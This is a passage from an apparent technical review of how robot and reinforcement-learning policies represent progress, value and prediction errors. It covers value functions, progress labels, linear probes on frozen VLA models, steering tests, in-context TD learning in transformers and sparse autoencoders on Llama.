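The value function learns from complete returns, not from TD errors. In the run with the dropped cup, its labels would rise from −41 to −40 at the drop, but its prediction should fall because frames with a cup on the table come from runs that took longer or failed. The prediction would fall only if the data contains enough dropped cups. A network that memorised its training runs would instead count down to the end of each one, as Hilton and colleagues suspected of their *CoinRun* networks trained on only 100 levels.

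To improve the policy, Amin and colleagues compute an advantage over N steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here o is the robot's observation. If the average number of steps left falls from 22 to 12 over ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 12 + 22 = 0. If the cup drops and the number instead rises to 42 over those ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 42 + 22 = −30. During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" when the advantage is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Once deployed, it always receives "Advantage: positive".

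The conference version, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), compares the improved policy with one fine-tuned on demonstrations. When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the improved policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Another experiment targeted a single mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

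These gains are only indirect evidence that the value function is accurate. Amin and colleagues got far worse results when they used the same robot data with two other ways of improving the policy, so the gains also depend on the training method. The direct evidence is plots of selected runs, in which the value falls when an arm crumples a folded shirt or tips over a water filter.

### Labels that fall after a mistake

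Wang and colleagues designed their progress labels to fall when the robot makes a mistake. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 runs by one type of robot, about 15.7 hours in total. In one task the robot turns parcels label side up and pushes them away, and in the other it scans medicine bottles and puts them in a basket. The dataset marks the stages of each run, such as grasping, scanning and placing, and every frame that shows an error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped bottle.

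Each stage covers a fixed share of the progress scale, and the target rises in a straight line within it. During a mistake the target falls, and afterwards it rises more steeply so as to reach the end of the stage on time. If v is the progress just before a mistake that lasts L frames, and α is the slope of the line before it, the target falls in each frame by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

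Suppose the cup-carrying stage runs from step 30 to step 100 and covers progress from 0.3 to 1. The slope is 0.01 per step, so the target is 0.6 when the cup drops at step 60. The target then falls by 0.01 per step to 0.4 at step 80, when the robot has the cup again, and rises by 0.03 per step to reach 1 at step 100.

These labels still depend partly on time, because the target rises with time within a stage and a mistake lowers it by an amount that depends on how long the mistake lasts. A cup that rolls away and takes twenty steps to recover lowers the target by the same amount as one that cracks and lies on the table for twenty steps. All the runs end in success, so the dataset can test whether an estimator follows a setback, but not whether it can tell a setback from a failure.

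Wang and colleagues also trained an estimator, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a distribution over 201 levels of progress. The memory helps because a robot can see nearly the same scene at different stages. When the distribution has peaks at 0.3 and 0.7, its average of 0.5 may match neither stage, so REMORA takes the peak closest to its previous estimate.

The table compares REMORA with SARM, an earlier estimator that Wang and colleagues trained on the same targets. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and jitter is the average change in slope between successive predictions, multiplied by 1,000.

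| Task | Estimator | Average error | Rank correlation with target | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 4.2 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 12.9 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 | 5.7 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 | 16.6 |

The parcel task barely tests how the estimators handle mistakes, since only one of its 196 test runs contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle runs. On the bottle runs, REMORA's estimates were much smoother than SARM's, but its average error was only slightly smaller and it ordered the frames less well. Even in these runs, mistakes cover only about 3% of the frames with stage labels, so an estimator could miss many of them and still have a low average error. Measuring the error separately on frames during and just after mistakes would be a better test.

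Choosing the closest peak mattered more. When Wang and colleagues used the median of the same distributions instead, the average error on bottles rose from 0.033 to 0.060. The rule may be a drawback for an alarm, because if the cup slips and the distribution briefly has peaks at both the old and the new level, REMORA will stay with the old one.

*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced elapsed time with labels from a pretrained reward model. The reward model produces these labels from a completed run, using the last frame as a picture of the goal. The estimator learns to predict them from the current images, the instruction and a video of someone doing the task, without access to the end of the run. Any mistakes the reward model makes carry over into the labels.

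Macesanu and colleagues use progress estimates to find a demonstration at the same stage as the robot, then give it to the policy as an example. This raised the success rate on unfamiliar tasks, but the paper reports two different increases, from 6.2% to 23.8% in the abstract and from 2.7% to 25.0% in the list of contributions.

### Advancing, stalled and regressing segments

A simple check on a progress estimator is to give it short pieces of runs that people have already sorted. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, did this with an estimator that measures distance to a goal. It takes a VLA policy's internal activations for the current image and for an image of the goal, and maps each to a point z in a space with 32 dimensions. The value is minus the distance between the two points:

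$$V(o_t,o_g)=-\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert$$

Although the method emphasizes geometry, much of its training signal still comes from counting steps. One part of the training objective trains the distance to equal (g − t)/H, where t is the current step, g is the final step of the run and H is the number of actions that the policy outputs at once. Another applies a TD rule with a reward of −1 for each group of H actions. A third pulls the endpoints of successful runs of the same task together and pushes them away from those of failed runs and other tasks. When Qing and colleagues removed the explicit step count, the final policy's average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, fell from 99.1% to 96.8%.

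The score for a group of actions is the change in value minus 1. A group that brings the robot one unit closer to the goal scores 0, one that leaves the distance unchanged scores −1, and one that moves the robot a unit further away scores −2. A group can therefore score 0 for ordinary progress and below 0 for slower progress.

For each of four real tasks, including folding clothes and stacking plates, Qing and colleagues labelled ten segments in which the robot advanced, ten in which it stalled and ten in which it regressed. They averaged the score over each segment. In all four tasks, the median of these averages was highest for advancing segments, lower for stalled segments and lowest for regressing segments.

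A frame counter couldn't produce this pattern, because it rises at the same rate in every segment. If the three medians fell in random order in each task, the chance of all four tasks showing this order would be about 1 in 1,300. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, though three of them shared a policy. The order of the medians also doesn't show how much the values for individual segments overlap, which matters because an alarm has to classify one segment at a time.

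In one of the plotted runs, the value falls sharply when a red block slips from the gripper and rises again after the robot recovers. This estimator's labels count steps, but like the value function in π\*0.6, it can respond to setbacks because it learns from many runs with different outcomes.

### What a separate judge leaves open

Most of these estimators are separate networks that evaluate a policy from outside. The value function in π\*0.6 has its own weights, and Amin and colleagues note that the deployed policy doesn't query it. In the robot experiments with VLAC, a 2-billion-parameter model chose the actions and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the reward. Such an estimator could detect a dropped cup immediately while the policy kept moving the empty gripper toward a drawer.

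The policy in π\*0.6 does learn from the value function, through the text about advantage. To use that text, the policy has to distinguish better actions from worse ones in a given situation, but it can do so without representing how likely it is to succeed, as the softmax example showed.

VLAC can produce both actions and progress scores from the same weights, depending on the prompt. A correct score shows that the network can compare two images when prompted to, but not that it makes the same comparison while choosing an action.

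REMORA and PF-RL provide stronger hints because both build on networks trained to control robots. On parcels, REMORA's average error was slightly lower when Wang and colleagues froze its vision-language backbone (0.0110) than when they retrained it (0.0115). The frozen features must have contained information useful for estimating progress, but REMORA's memory also learned to combine them across time.

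PF-RL's progress estimator resembles a probe, because it reads the policy's last-layer activations and training it doesn't change them. But it is a nonlinear network that also receives an image of the goal, so it may compute progress even if the policy doesn't. Qing and colleagues also plotted the policy's raw activations in three dimensions, and early and late stages of a task overlapped heavily. The plot shows only the three directions in which the activations vary most, so a direction with less variance could still track progress. A linear probe on the frozen policy could test for this.

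## How to test whether a policy represents progress

A probe that predicts progress from a policy's activations may only be detecting elapsed time, the task or the arm's position. The procedure below, written for a policy that puts cups in drawers, rules out such explanations.

1. Choose the target and write down its formula. A probe that accurately predicts the time left in successful runs may still be poor at predicting the probability of success.
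2. Collect successful and failed runs of the same tasks. In successful runs the arm is nearly always above the drawer near the end, so its position alone predicts progress. Failed runs include arms that reach the drawer with an empty gripper.
3. Freeze the policy. Otherwise, fitting the probe could put the information into the policy.
4. Fit a linear probe, which is less able than a large one to work out progress by itself.
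5. Test the probe on new runs, then on whole tasks that it has never seen. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the training and test data must not share a run. Holding out tasks rules out a probe that has learned a separate rule for each task.
6. Fit the same kind of probe to nuisance variables, such as the step count and the task's name, and to features that no policy learned. These can come from a network with random weights or an image model that has never controlled a robot. If they predict the target equally well, the result is no evidence that the policy computed anything.
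7. Compare moments from the same task and the same time step. The probe then gains nothing from detecting that a task is hard or that a run has gone on for a long time.
8. Intervene on the activations and watch what the policy does. Only this step can show that the policy uses the information.

### Probes on frozen robot policies

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) carried out most of these steps on several imitation-trained VLA models, including π0.5, a predecessor of π\*0.6.

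The main data came from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, pushing a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 runs, some successful and some failed, with 311,719 frames in total. In a successful run of T steps, the label at step t was

$$v_t=\gamma^{\,T-1-t},\qquad \gamma=0.99$$

and every frame of a failed run got a label of 0. The label is the discounted return when the only reward is 1 for success. At step 80, it is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, in a run of 100 steps, and 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.50, in a run of 150 steps. A failed run has a label of 0 from its first frame, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

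The probes were *ridge regressions*, which are linear models with a penalty λ on large weights. Fitting one means choosing w and b to minimise

$$\sum_t\left(v_t-w\cdot h_t-b\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average label v̄:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(v_t-\hat v_t)^2}{\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2}$$

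A perfect probe gets a score of 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. The table also includes two image models that are not policies, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

| Source of features | R² on new runs of familiar tasks | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a VLA model | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
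| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection, with no training | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's readings of its own position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that neither elapsed time nor a task label could have produced the probes' scores. But they measured time as the fraction of the run elapsed, which is a weak substitute for the step count. Most successful runs took fewer than 150 steps and the limit was 300, so a frame from step 200 probably comes from a failed run. The step count could therefore predict the labels better than the fraction elapsed. Another baseline, "time-to-go", is one minus the fraction elapsed, so it adds no information.

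### Matching on task and time

The matched comparison controls for elapsed time much better. Zhang and colleagues paired frames from the same task and step whose labels differed by at least 0.20. A probe was correct if its output was higher for the frame with the higher label. They tested probes on two of π0.5's layers, with five random seeds each, on 4,605 pairs from three tasks. The probes ordered 92.2% of the pairs correctly on average, and the worst probe ordered 89.6%. A probe that read out only the task and step count would have scored 50%.

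So π0.5's activations do contain information about success beyond the task and the time. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the probe relies on how the scene looks. For example, the two frames in a pair can come from successful runs, one ending at step 100 and the other at step 150. By step 80, the plate may be further along in the first run, and a probe could order the pair correctly from the plate's position. Zhang and colleagues didn't test DINOv2 or the random projection on these pairs, and either might have done nearly as well. The 4,605 pairs also aren't all independent, because the same two runs can supply a pair at many steps.

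As a control, Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as the higher one, and accuracy fell to about 50%. That would happen with any probe, so it checks only the scoring. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a more useful control in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, training new probes on shuffled labels. Even large nonlinear probes did much worse on shuffled labels than on real ones, so the probes weren't simply memorising the data.

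### Choosing actions with a probe

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to choose π0.5's actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 action sequences. The simulator tried the first five actions of each and returned to where it had started. If any of these attempts completed the task, the selector took the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise it chose

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\left[z(r_k)+z(s_k)\right]$$

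where r_k is the simulator's reward for attempt k, s_k is the probe's score for the resulting scene, and z puts each quantity on a common scale across the 16 attempts. The table compares the selector's success rates with those of π0.5 acting by itself and of a random choice among the same 16 proposals.

| Task | Runs per method | π0.5 by itself | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
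| Put the bottle on the rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, the selector raised success by 17.7 percentage points over π0.5 alone, and a random choice raised it by 7. Some of those 7 points may come from replanning after every five actions, since π0.5 alone carried out each full sequence. The selector beat a random choice by 10.7 points on the plate task (p = 0.003) and 8 points on the rack task (p = 0.03). On the drawer task the difference was only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Pooled across the three tasks, with 450 runs per method, the selector succeeded 42.4% of the time and a random choice 36.9% (p = 0.06). Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks that π0.5 completed at least 98% of the time.

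The remaining gain can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the selector also used the simulator's success signal and reward. If the reward was zero until success, most of the selector's choices depended on the probe, but the success signal could still have prevented failures near the end of runs. The study didn't test a selector that used the simulator's signals without the probe, so the probe's own contribution is unknown.

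The gain also does not show that π0.5 itself uses the information. The simulator looked ahead to produce the scenes that the probe scored, and a DINOv2 probe could have scored the same scenes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that a probe of the current state misses how a quantity will change under a candidate action. It proposes testing whether the current activations and the action together predict the later quantity. If that quantity is success, the probe estimates an action value, Q(s,a), without simulating ahead.

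### How much is already in the picture

DINOv2 has never controlled a robot, yet its R² of 0.69 is 94% of π0.5's. The random projection reaches 75% of π0.5's score without any training. The gap between π0.5 and DINOv2 may be slightly inflated, because the table gives the best layer for each model and there were more π0.5 layers to choose from.

π0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which never receives the instruction. They can't represent progress toward the instructed goal separately from what the scene shows. A probe can still do well on them, because an arm that is pushing a plate gives away which task it is doing.

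The probes also transferred poorly to new tasks in other benchmarks. On RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks, probes on π0.5's vision encoder had an average R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on new ones, which is worse than guessing the average label. On a third benchmark, CALVIN, the R² for OpenVLA fell from 0.30 to 0.04. The probes seem to have learned what success looks like in particular tasks.

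Bhardwaj and colleagues provide better evidence that robot training adds to what probes can read from a model. They compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model at its core, on a simulated benchmark called VLABench. Using only successful demonstrations, they probed both models for the fraction of time left, 1 − t/T. The probes could predict it from PaliGemma but did substantially better on π0.5, even before π0.5 had trained on VLABench, so familiarity with that simulator can't explain the difference.

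In the follow-up *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that probes had an R² of 0.83 for π0.5 and 0.69 for PaliGemma on successful runs. The probes detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.93 for π0.5 and 0.88 for PaliGemma. The researchers also tested Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge progress in robot videos. Probes on its activations had an R² of 0.63, which rose to 0.76 after Robometer was trained further on runs from VLABench.

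Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute π0.5's advantage to training on robot actions. The models also differ in which robot images they saw and how many, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of actions. A fairer test would train two copies of PaliGemma on the same robot videos, one with the true actions and one with actions taken from other videos.

### A search for value without labels

Researchers don't always have labels for value. In a project update on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find value without labels in PPO agents that play the two-player game *Pong*. They adapted *contrast-consistent search*, a method developed for language models. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They ran the network on each moment of a game from both players' perspectives and trained a linear probe so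 that its outputs for the two perspectives would sum to zero. An extra term in the loss kept the probe from outputting zero for everything.

The agent studied most had separate actor and critic networks. The probe found something that looked like value in the critic's last layer. In the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing the strength of the extra term made little difference.

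The training objective can explain this failure. "The ball is on my side" is true for one player exactly when it is false for the other, so it satisfies the consistency rule as well as value does. The probe can learn whichever such feature is most prominent in the activations. Dumas and colleagues suggest first removing the ball's side and direction from the data, but they did not test this properly. They expect it to be harder in complex games, where nobody can list all the prominent features in advance.

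Probes that learned from the critic's outputs read value from the actor better. But this critic gave nearly even values until the ball had passed the paddle, so its outputs contained little advance warning. Dumas and colleagues judged the probes from videos and didn't measure their accuracy against the critic's outputs or actual returns. It is therefore still unclear whether the actor represents value.

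As a better test, a commenter proposed editing the game so that the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance. The ball's side and direction would stay the same while the chance of losing the point rises, so only a readout related to value should change.

### Does probe accuracy predict learning?

In Atari games, encoders with higher probe scores mostly produce better agents, as we would expect if the probes measure something that agents need. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained image encoders without using rewards, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict whether a reward occurs in a given frame. They then trained agents on top of the same encoders. Across the nine set-ups in their results, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the agent's typical game score was about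 0.93. For probes that predicted an expert's next action, the correlation was only 0.39.

In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran similar reward probes on 26 Atari games. Across their 11 pretraining methods, probe results again had a correlation of about 0.95 with typical game scores. The probes predicted average scores less reliably, since the method with the highest average, which a few games had pushed up, ranked only seventh on the reward probes.

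Both studies probed for immediate reward, which is like value with γ = 0, so a good probe result doesn't show that an encoder supports forecasts of distant rewards. The 2022 paper also warns that probes can't rank encoders when the target is too easy. If frames with rewards look completely different from the rest, even random features will separate them.

Such a correlation can mislead. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to rearrange the tiles of a scrambled picture and probed their encoders for the position of every tile. Higher probe accuracy correlated with fewer training steps needed to learn the puzzle (r = −0.81). But this figure combines agents trained on one picture with agents trained on many. More pictures make the tiles harder to identify and the puzzle harder to learn, which could produce much of the correlation.

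When the number of pictures is the same, the link between probe accuracy and learning speed can disappear. With ten pictures, one agent had a probe accuracy of 89.7% and learned in 0.82 million steps, while another had 89.5% and needed 9.17 million. The agents used different learning algorithms (SAC and PPO), a difference that a probe of the encoder doesn't measure. Probe scores can help a developer choose between encoders, but they don't show that a particular policy uses what the probe reads.

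### Tests that separate the hypotheses

Suppose a probe's output rises steadily as a robot carries a cup to a drawer. The table lists what different explanations for this rise predict in three experiments.

| What the probe reads | Someone takes the cup but the arm moves on | Same image, different goal | Changing the readout after a grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the arm | Keeps rising | No change | No effect on retrying |
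| Look of the whole scene | Falls | No change | No effect on retrying |
| Progress toward the goal, which the policy doesn't use | Falls | Changes | No effect on retrying |
| Progress toward the goal, which the policy uses | Falls | Changes | Makes retrying more or less likely |

**Undone progress.** Returning the scene and the robot to exactly how they were at step 10 is an informative test only for a policy with memory, which might be counting steps. In these studies, π0.5 receives the current images, the robot's position and the instruction, with no record of earlier steps. If all of these are the same as at step 10, its activations will be too, so any probe will give the same reading as it did then and pass the test.

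For π0.5, the experimenter should instead create a scene in which the arm and the cup give conflicting evidence about progress. If someone takes the cup out of the gripper on the way to the drawer, the arm still looks as it does late in a successful run, but the robot has lost most of its progress. A readout of the arm's position would miss this, while one of the whole scene could detect the missing cup without representing a goal. The next test therefore keeps the image fixed.

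**Changed goals.** Let goal A be to put the cup in the drawer and goal B to put it on a shelf. In image x_A the cup is almost in the drawer, and in image x_B it is almost on the shelf. If p is the probe's output, the quantity to measure is

$$D=\left[p(x_A,A)-p(x_A,B)\right]-\left[p(x_B,A)-p(x_B,B)\right]$$

A probe for progress might output 0.9 when the image and goal match and 0.3 when they don't, which gives D = 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. A readout of the image alone gives D = 0, and so does a readout that adds a fixed amount for each instruction, because that amount appears in both brackets and cancels.

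Zhang and colleagues' goal-swap test on π0.5 measured only the first bracket, and the results were inconsistent. One probe scored the original goal higher than a substitute in 53.7% of cases, but the same kind of probe with another random seed did so in only 45.5%. The first probe scored the original goal higher in 91% of cases on the rack task and in 9% on the top-drawer task. This gap could arise if drawer instructions lowered the probe's output in every scene, and measuring the second bracket would reveal that.

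Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The output of a probe with an R² of 0.95 hardly changed. According to the paper's notation, this probe was applied to the input of the language model's first block, averaged over all image and word tokens. The image and the words have not yet interacted at that point, so changing a word can only shift any linear probe's output by the same amount in every scene, and D would be zero.

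Another probe was trained on a later layer, with extra examples in which the instruction named the wrong object and the label was always "no progress". This probe did respond to changed instructions, but its R² fell to 0.33. It may also have learned to detect a mismatch between the words and the scene, since every mismatch had the same label.

The test is also harder to interpret if the policy ignores the new instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the named fruit and let π0.5 act, it still reached for the original one in all ten runs. Its progress toward that fruit had not changed, so a readout that stayed the same might have been correct.

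Removing a policy's instruction doesn't reliably stop it from completing tasks. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that π0.5, given an empty instruction, completed some task in 94.0% of runs but the designated task in only 9.0%. With the normal instruction, it completed the designated task in 96.0% of runs. A changed-goal test should therefore use instructions that the policy is known to follow, and compare the readout with what the robot then does.

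**Retrying and stopping.** To raise a linear probe's output by Δ, a researcher can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

$$h'=h+\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The new output is w·h + Δ + b, which is Δ higher than before. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this method to move the readout forward by a fifth of a run. The change didn't show up in probes on later layers, and the policy's actions didn't become like those the demonstrator took later in the run. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of change.

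The decision to retry or stop may also be a better behaviour to test than later actions, because it is more likely to depend on an estimate of progress. If the camera shows a cup on the table, a sensible policy will reach for it whatever its estimate. An estimate of progress is useful when the policy can retry or stop, just as value became useful to the robot in the earlier example because it could start again.

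After a missed grasp, the experimenter would raise the readout and see whether the robot carries its empty gripper to the drawer instead of trying again. After a good grasp, the experimenter would lower the readout and see whether the robot lets go and repeats the grasp. Another option is to remove the information from the activations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) checks probes for robot actions this way, by projecting out the direction that the probe reads:

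$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Every state then gives the same output, b. If the policy relies on this direction to notice missed grasps, it should retry less selectively.

An edit can also break the policy. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a fixed edit meant to raise a robot's arm. The arm went higher but hit the top of a microwave. A robot that stops retrying after an edit may just have lost the ability to grasp, so the experimenter should check that it can still complete ordinary grasps with the edit in place.

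A higher success rate after steering is also ambiguous evidence that a policy represents progress. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier on a policy's activations and uses the classifier's weights as a direction for steering the policy toward actions associated with success. If steering raises the success rate, the direction could represent progress, but it could also represent a firmer grip or a better approach angle.

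The experiment needs a policy that already retries, because an edit can't suppress a behaviour that never occurs. Suppose the policy retries after 80% of missed grasps. If it uses the progress readout, raising the readout should lower the retry rate, while random edits of the same size should barely change it.

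## Prediction-error signals in networks that learn within a context

Some networks get better at a task while their weights stay fixed. For example, a language model that is given a log of its earlier choices and their rewards can choose better on the next attempt. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. The learning happens in the activations, so a prediction error might appear there as well as in the training code.

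Suppose a lever has paid out on two of four pulls, so an agent expects a payout half the time. The lever then pays out again. The agent can use a prediction error to correct its estimate:

$$0.5+\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1-0.5)=0.6$$

It can also divide the three payouts by the five pulls. Both methods give 0.6, but only the first computes the error of 0.5. An agent that learns from rewards has to respond differently to good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't have to represent the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. Successful learning therefore makes an internal prediction error plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

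### Recurrent agents trained on many tasks

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on many versions of the same kind of task. At each step, the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward, and output action probabilities and a value estimate. In the simplest task, it chose between two levers whose chances of paying out changed from run to run. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new pairs of levers. It tried both levers in each pair and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem. Training had produced a second, faster learning process in the network's activations, an effect called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

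Individual units correlated with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the value of the current choice. In another task, the payout probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, and about 37% of units tracked the volatility. A prediction error can be computed from a recent reward and a value estimate, but Wang and colleagues calculated it from the reward and the network's value output rather than decoding it from the units.

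Their results show that the choice of comparison algorithm matters a lot. In a *two-step task*, each of two actions leads to its own second state 80% of the time and to the other action's state 20% of the time. The second state gives a reward with a probability that occasionally changes. Suppose the agent chooses action A, lands in the state that usually follows action B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner links the reward directly to the action and becomes more likely to choose A, while a *model-based* learner takes into account where each action usually leads and becomes more likely to choose B.

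The network behaved like a model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one (r² below 0.000001). The analysis used one of the eight trained networks.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the network's reward input with the prediction error, and the network behaved much as before. With the weights fixed, they then altered this input. Lowering the error when one lever gave a reward made the network choose that lever less, and raising the error when a lever gave no reward made the network choose it more. A recurrent network can therefore use a prediction error to guide its next choices. Because the error came from outside the network, the experiment doesn't show that a network will compute one for itself.

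*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports related evidence from mice trained on a task in which the better option switched from time to time. To improve across sessions, the mice needed changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Once they were experts, they could learn from trial to trial without such changes.

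### How a transformer can run TD learning

A transformer's layers can carry out successive rounds of learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a single layer can perform one round of TD learning on a whole list of past transitions.

For each transition j, the prompt holds the features xⱼ of the old state, the discounted features γx′ⱼ of the new state, and the reward rⱼ. A final column holds the features x_q of a state whose value the network has to estimate. With the right weights, each layer makes the update

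$$V(q)\leftarrow V(q)+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\,(x_j\cdot x_q)$$

where n is the number of transitions. The value of the final state rises if it resembles states that came just before good surprises.

The errors δⱼ are themselves activations. The network keeps one number for each transition, which starts out as the reward. Multiplying out the matrices shows that after every layer this number equals

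$$\delta_j=r_j+\gamma\,w\cdot x'_j-w\cdot x_j$$

which is the TD error under the current estimates. The vector w contains the weights of a linear value function. The network never stores w, but its outputs change exactly as if each layer had updated it.

Suppose the prompt describes one successful run with a cup. The cup moves from the table to the gripper, with a reward of 0, and then from the gripper to the drawer, with a reward of 1. Assume that γ = 1, each state has its own feature, and each layer corrects half of each error.

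| Layers completed | Value, cup on table | Value, cup in gripper | Error for the grasp | Error for reaching the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Value spreads back one state per layer, and the errors eventually shrink. A probe on a late layer could therefore miss an error that was large in an early one.

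Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested whether training would produce such weights by training a three-layer transformer to estimate values in 4,000 randomly generated tasks. All of its weights were free to change, yet they came to match the constructed ones closely, apart from their scale. This did not happen when every task had the same transitions or the same features, perhaps because the network could then store what it needed in its weights.

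The theory is weaker than the experiments. The proof about training covers only a single layer and does not guarantee that training will reach the right weights. In a single layer, the initial value estimates are all zero, so the TD errors are just the rewards. The proof therefore can't be used to distinguish TD learning from a simple weighted sum of rewards.

Later papers extend the construction. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that a transformer can also run an actor-critic algorithm. When Liang and Lai trained transformers to mimic a teacher that made actor-critic updates, the weights again matched the construction. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) uses one layer repeatedly, and each step of generated output performs another TD update. *One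 for All* (2026) covers transformers with non-linear attention, and *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how far a network can compress its record of past transitions and still estimate values accurately.

Other training can lead to a different mechanism. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, gave a three-layer transformer a record of someone exploring a maze and trained it to output the best action. In new 5 × 5 grids, it achieved nearly the maximum return after the reward had appeared once in the record, even from squares at least six steps away. This result alone doesn't rule out TD learning. If each layer ran one round of TD learning, three layers could spread value only three steps back when every square had its own feature, but overlapping features could carry it further. From their analysis of the network, Fang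 and Rajan concluded that it used neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning. It stored intermediate results in the activations for earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to act.

### Sparse autoencoders

None of these networks learned from ordinary text, as Llama 3 70B did. To look for TD errors in Llama, Demircan and colleagues first had to break its activations down into simpler parts, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few *features*:

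$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds the strength of each feature, and the matrix W_d turns these strengths back into an approximation of the original activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\beta\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Training uses no labels, so no feature is explicitly trained to match a TD error. To switch off feature i, a researcher sets zᵢ to zero, reconstructs the activations and puts the result back into the language model.

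Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's blocks in each of their three tasks. The autoencoders for the first task each had 16,384 features, of which only a few dozen were active.

### Llama plays a two-step game

In this version of the two-step task, choosing left or right leads to an apple or an orange, and a second choice of left or right earns points. A given pair of choices always has the same result. The prompt describes every earlier episode in words, including the points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It did much better than chance and often found the best pair of choices, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama performed at about chance.

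Demircan and colleagues then fitted several learning algorithms to Llama's choices. Q-learning, which learns action values from TD errors, fitted best. A *myopic* version, with γ = 0, fitted less well (p = 0.001). The difference in log-likelihood was 135 over the 100 runs, so a typical run's choices were about four times as probable under full Q-learning. Another algorithm, which favours whatever Llama did in its best episode so far, also fitted less well than Q-learning.

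To create more surprises, the researchers added versions of the game in which the points or the transitions changed partway through a run. They recorded Llama's activations just before each choice and compared every feature with the TD error of the Q-learning model. The best match was a feature in block 34 (r = 0.58).

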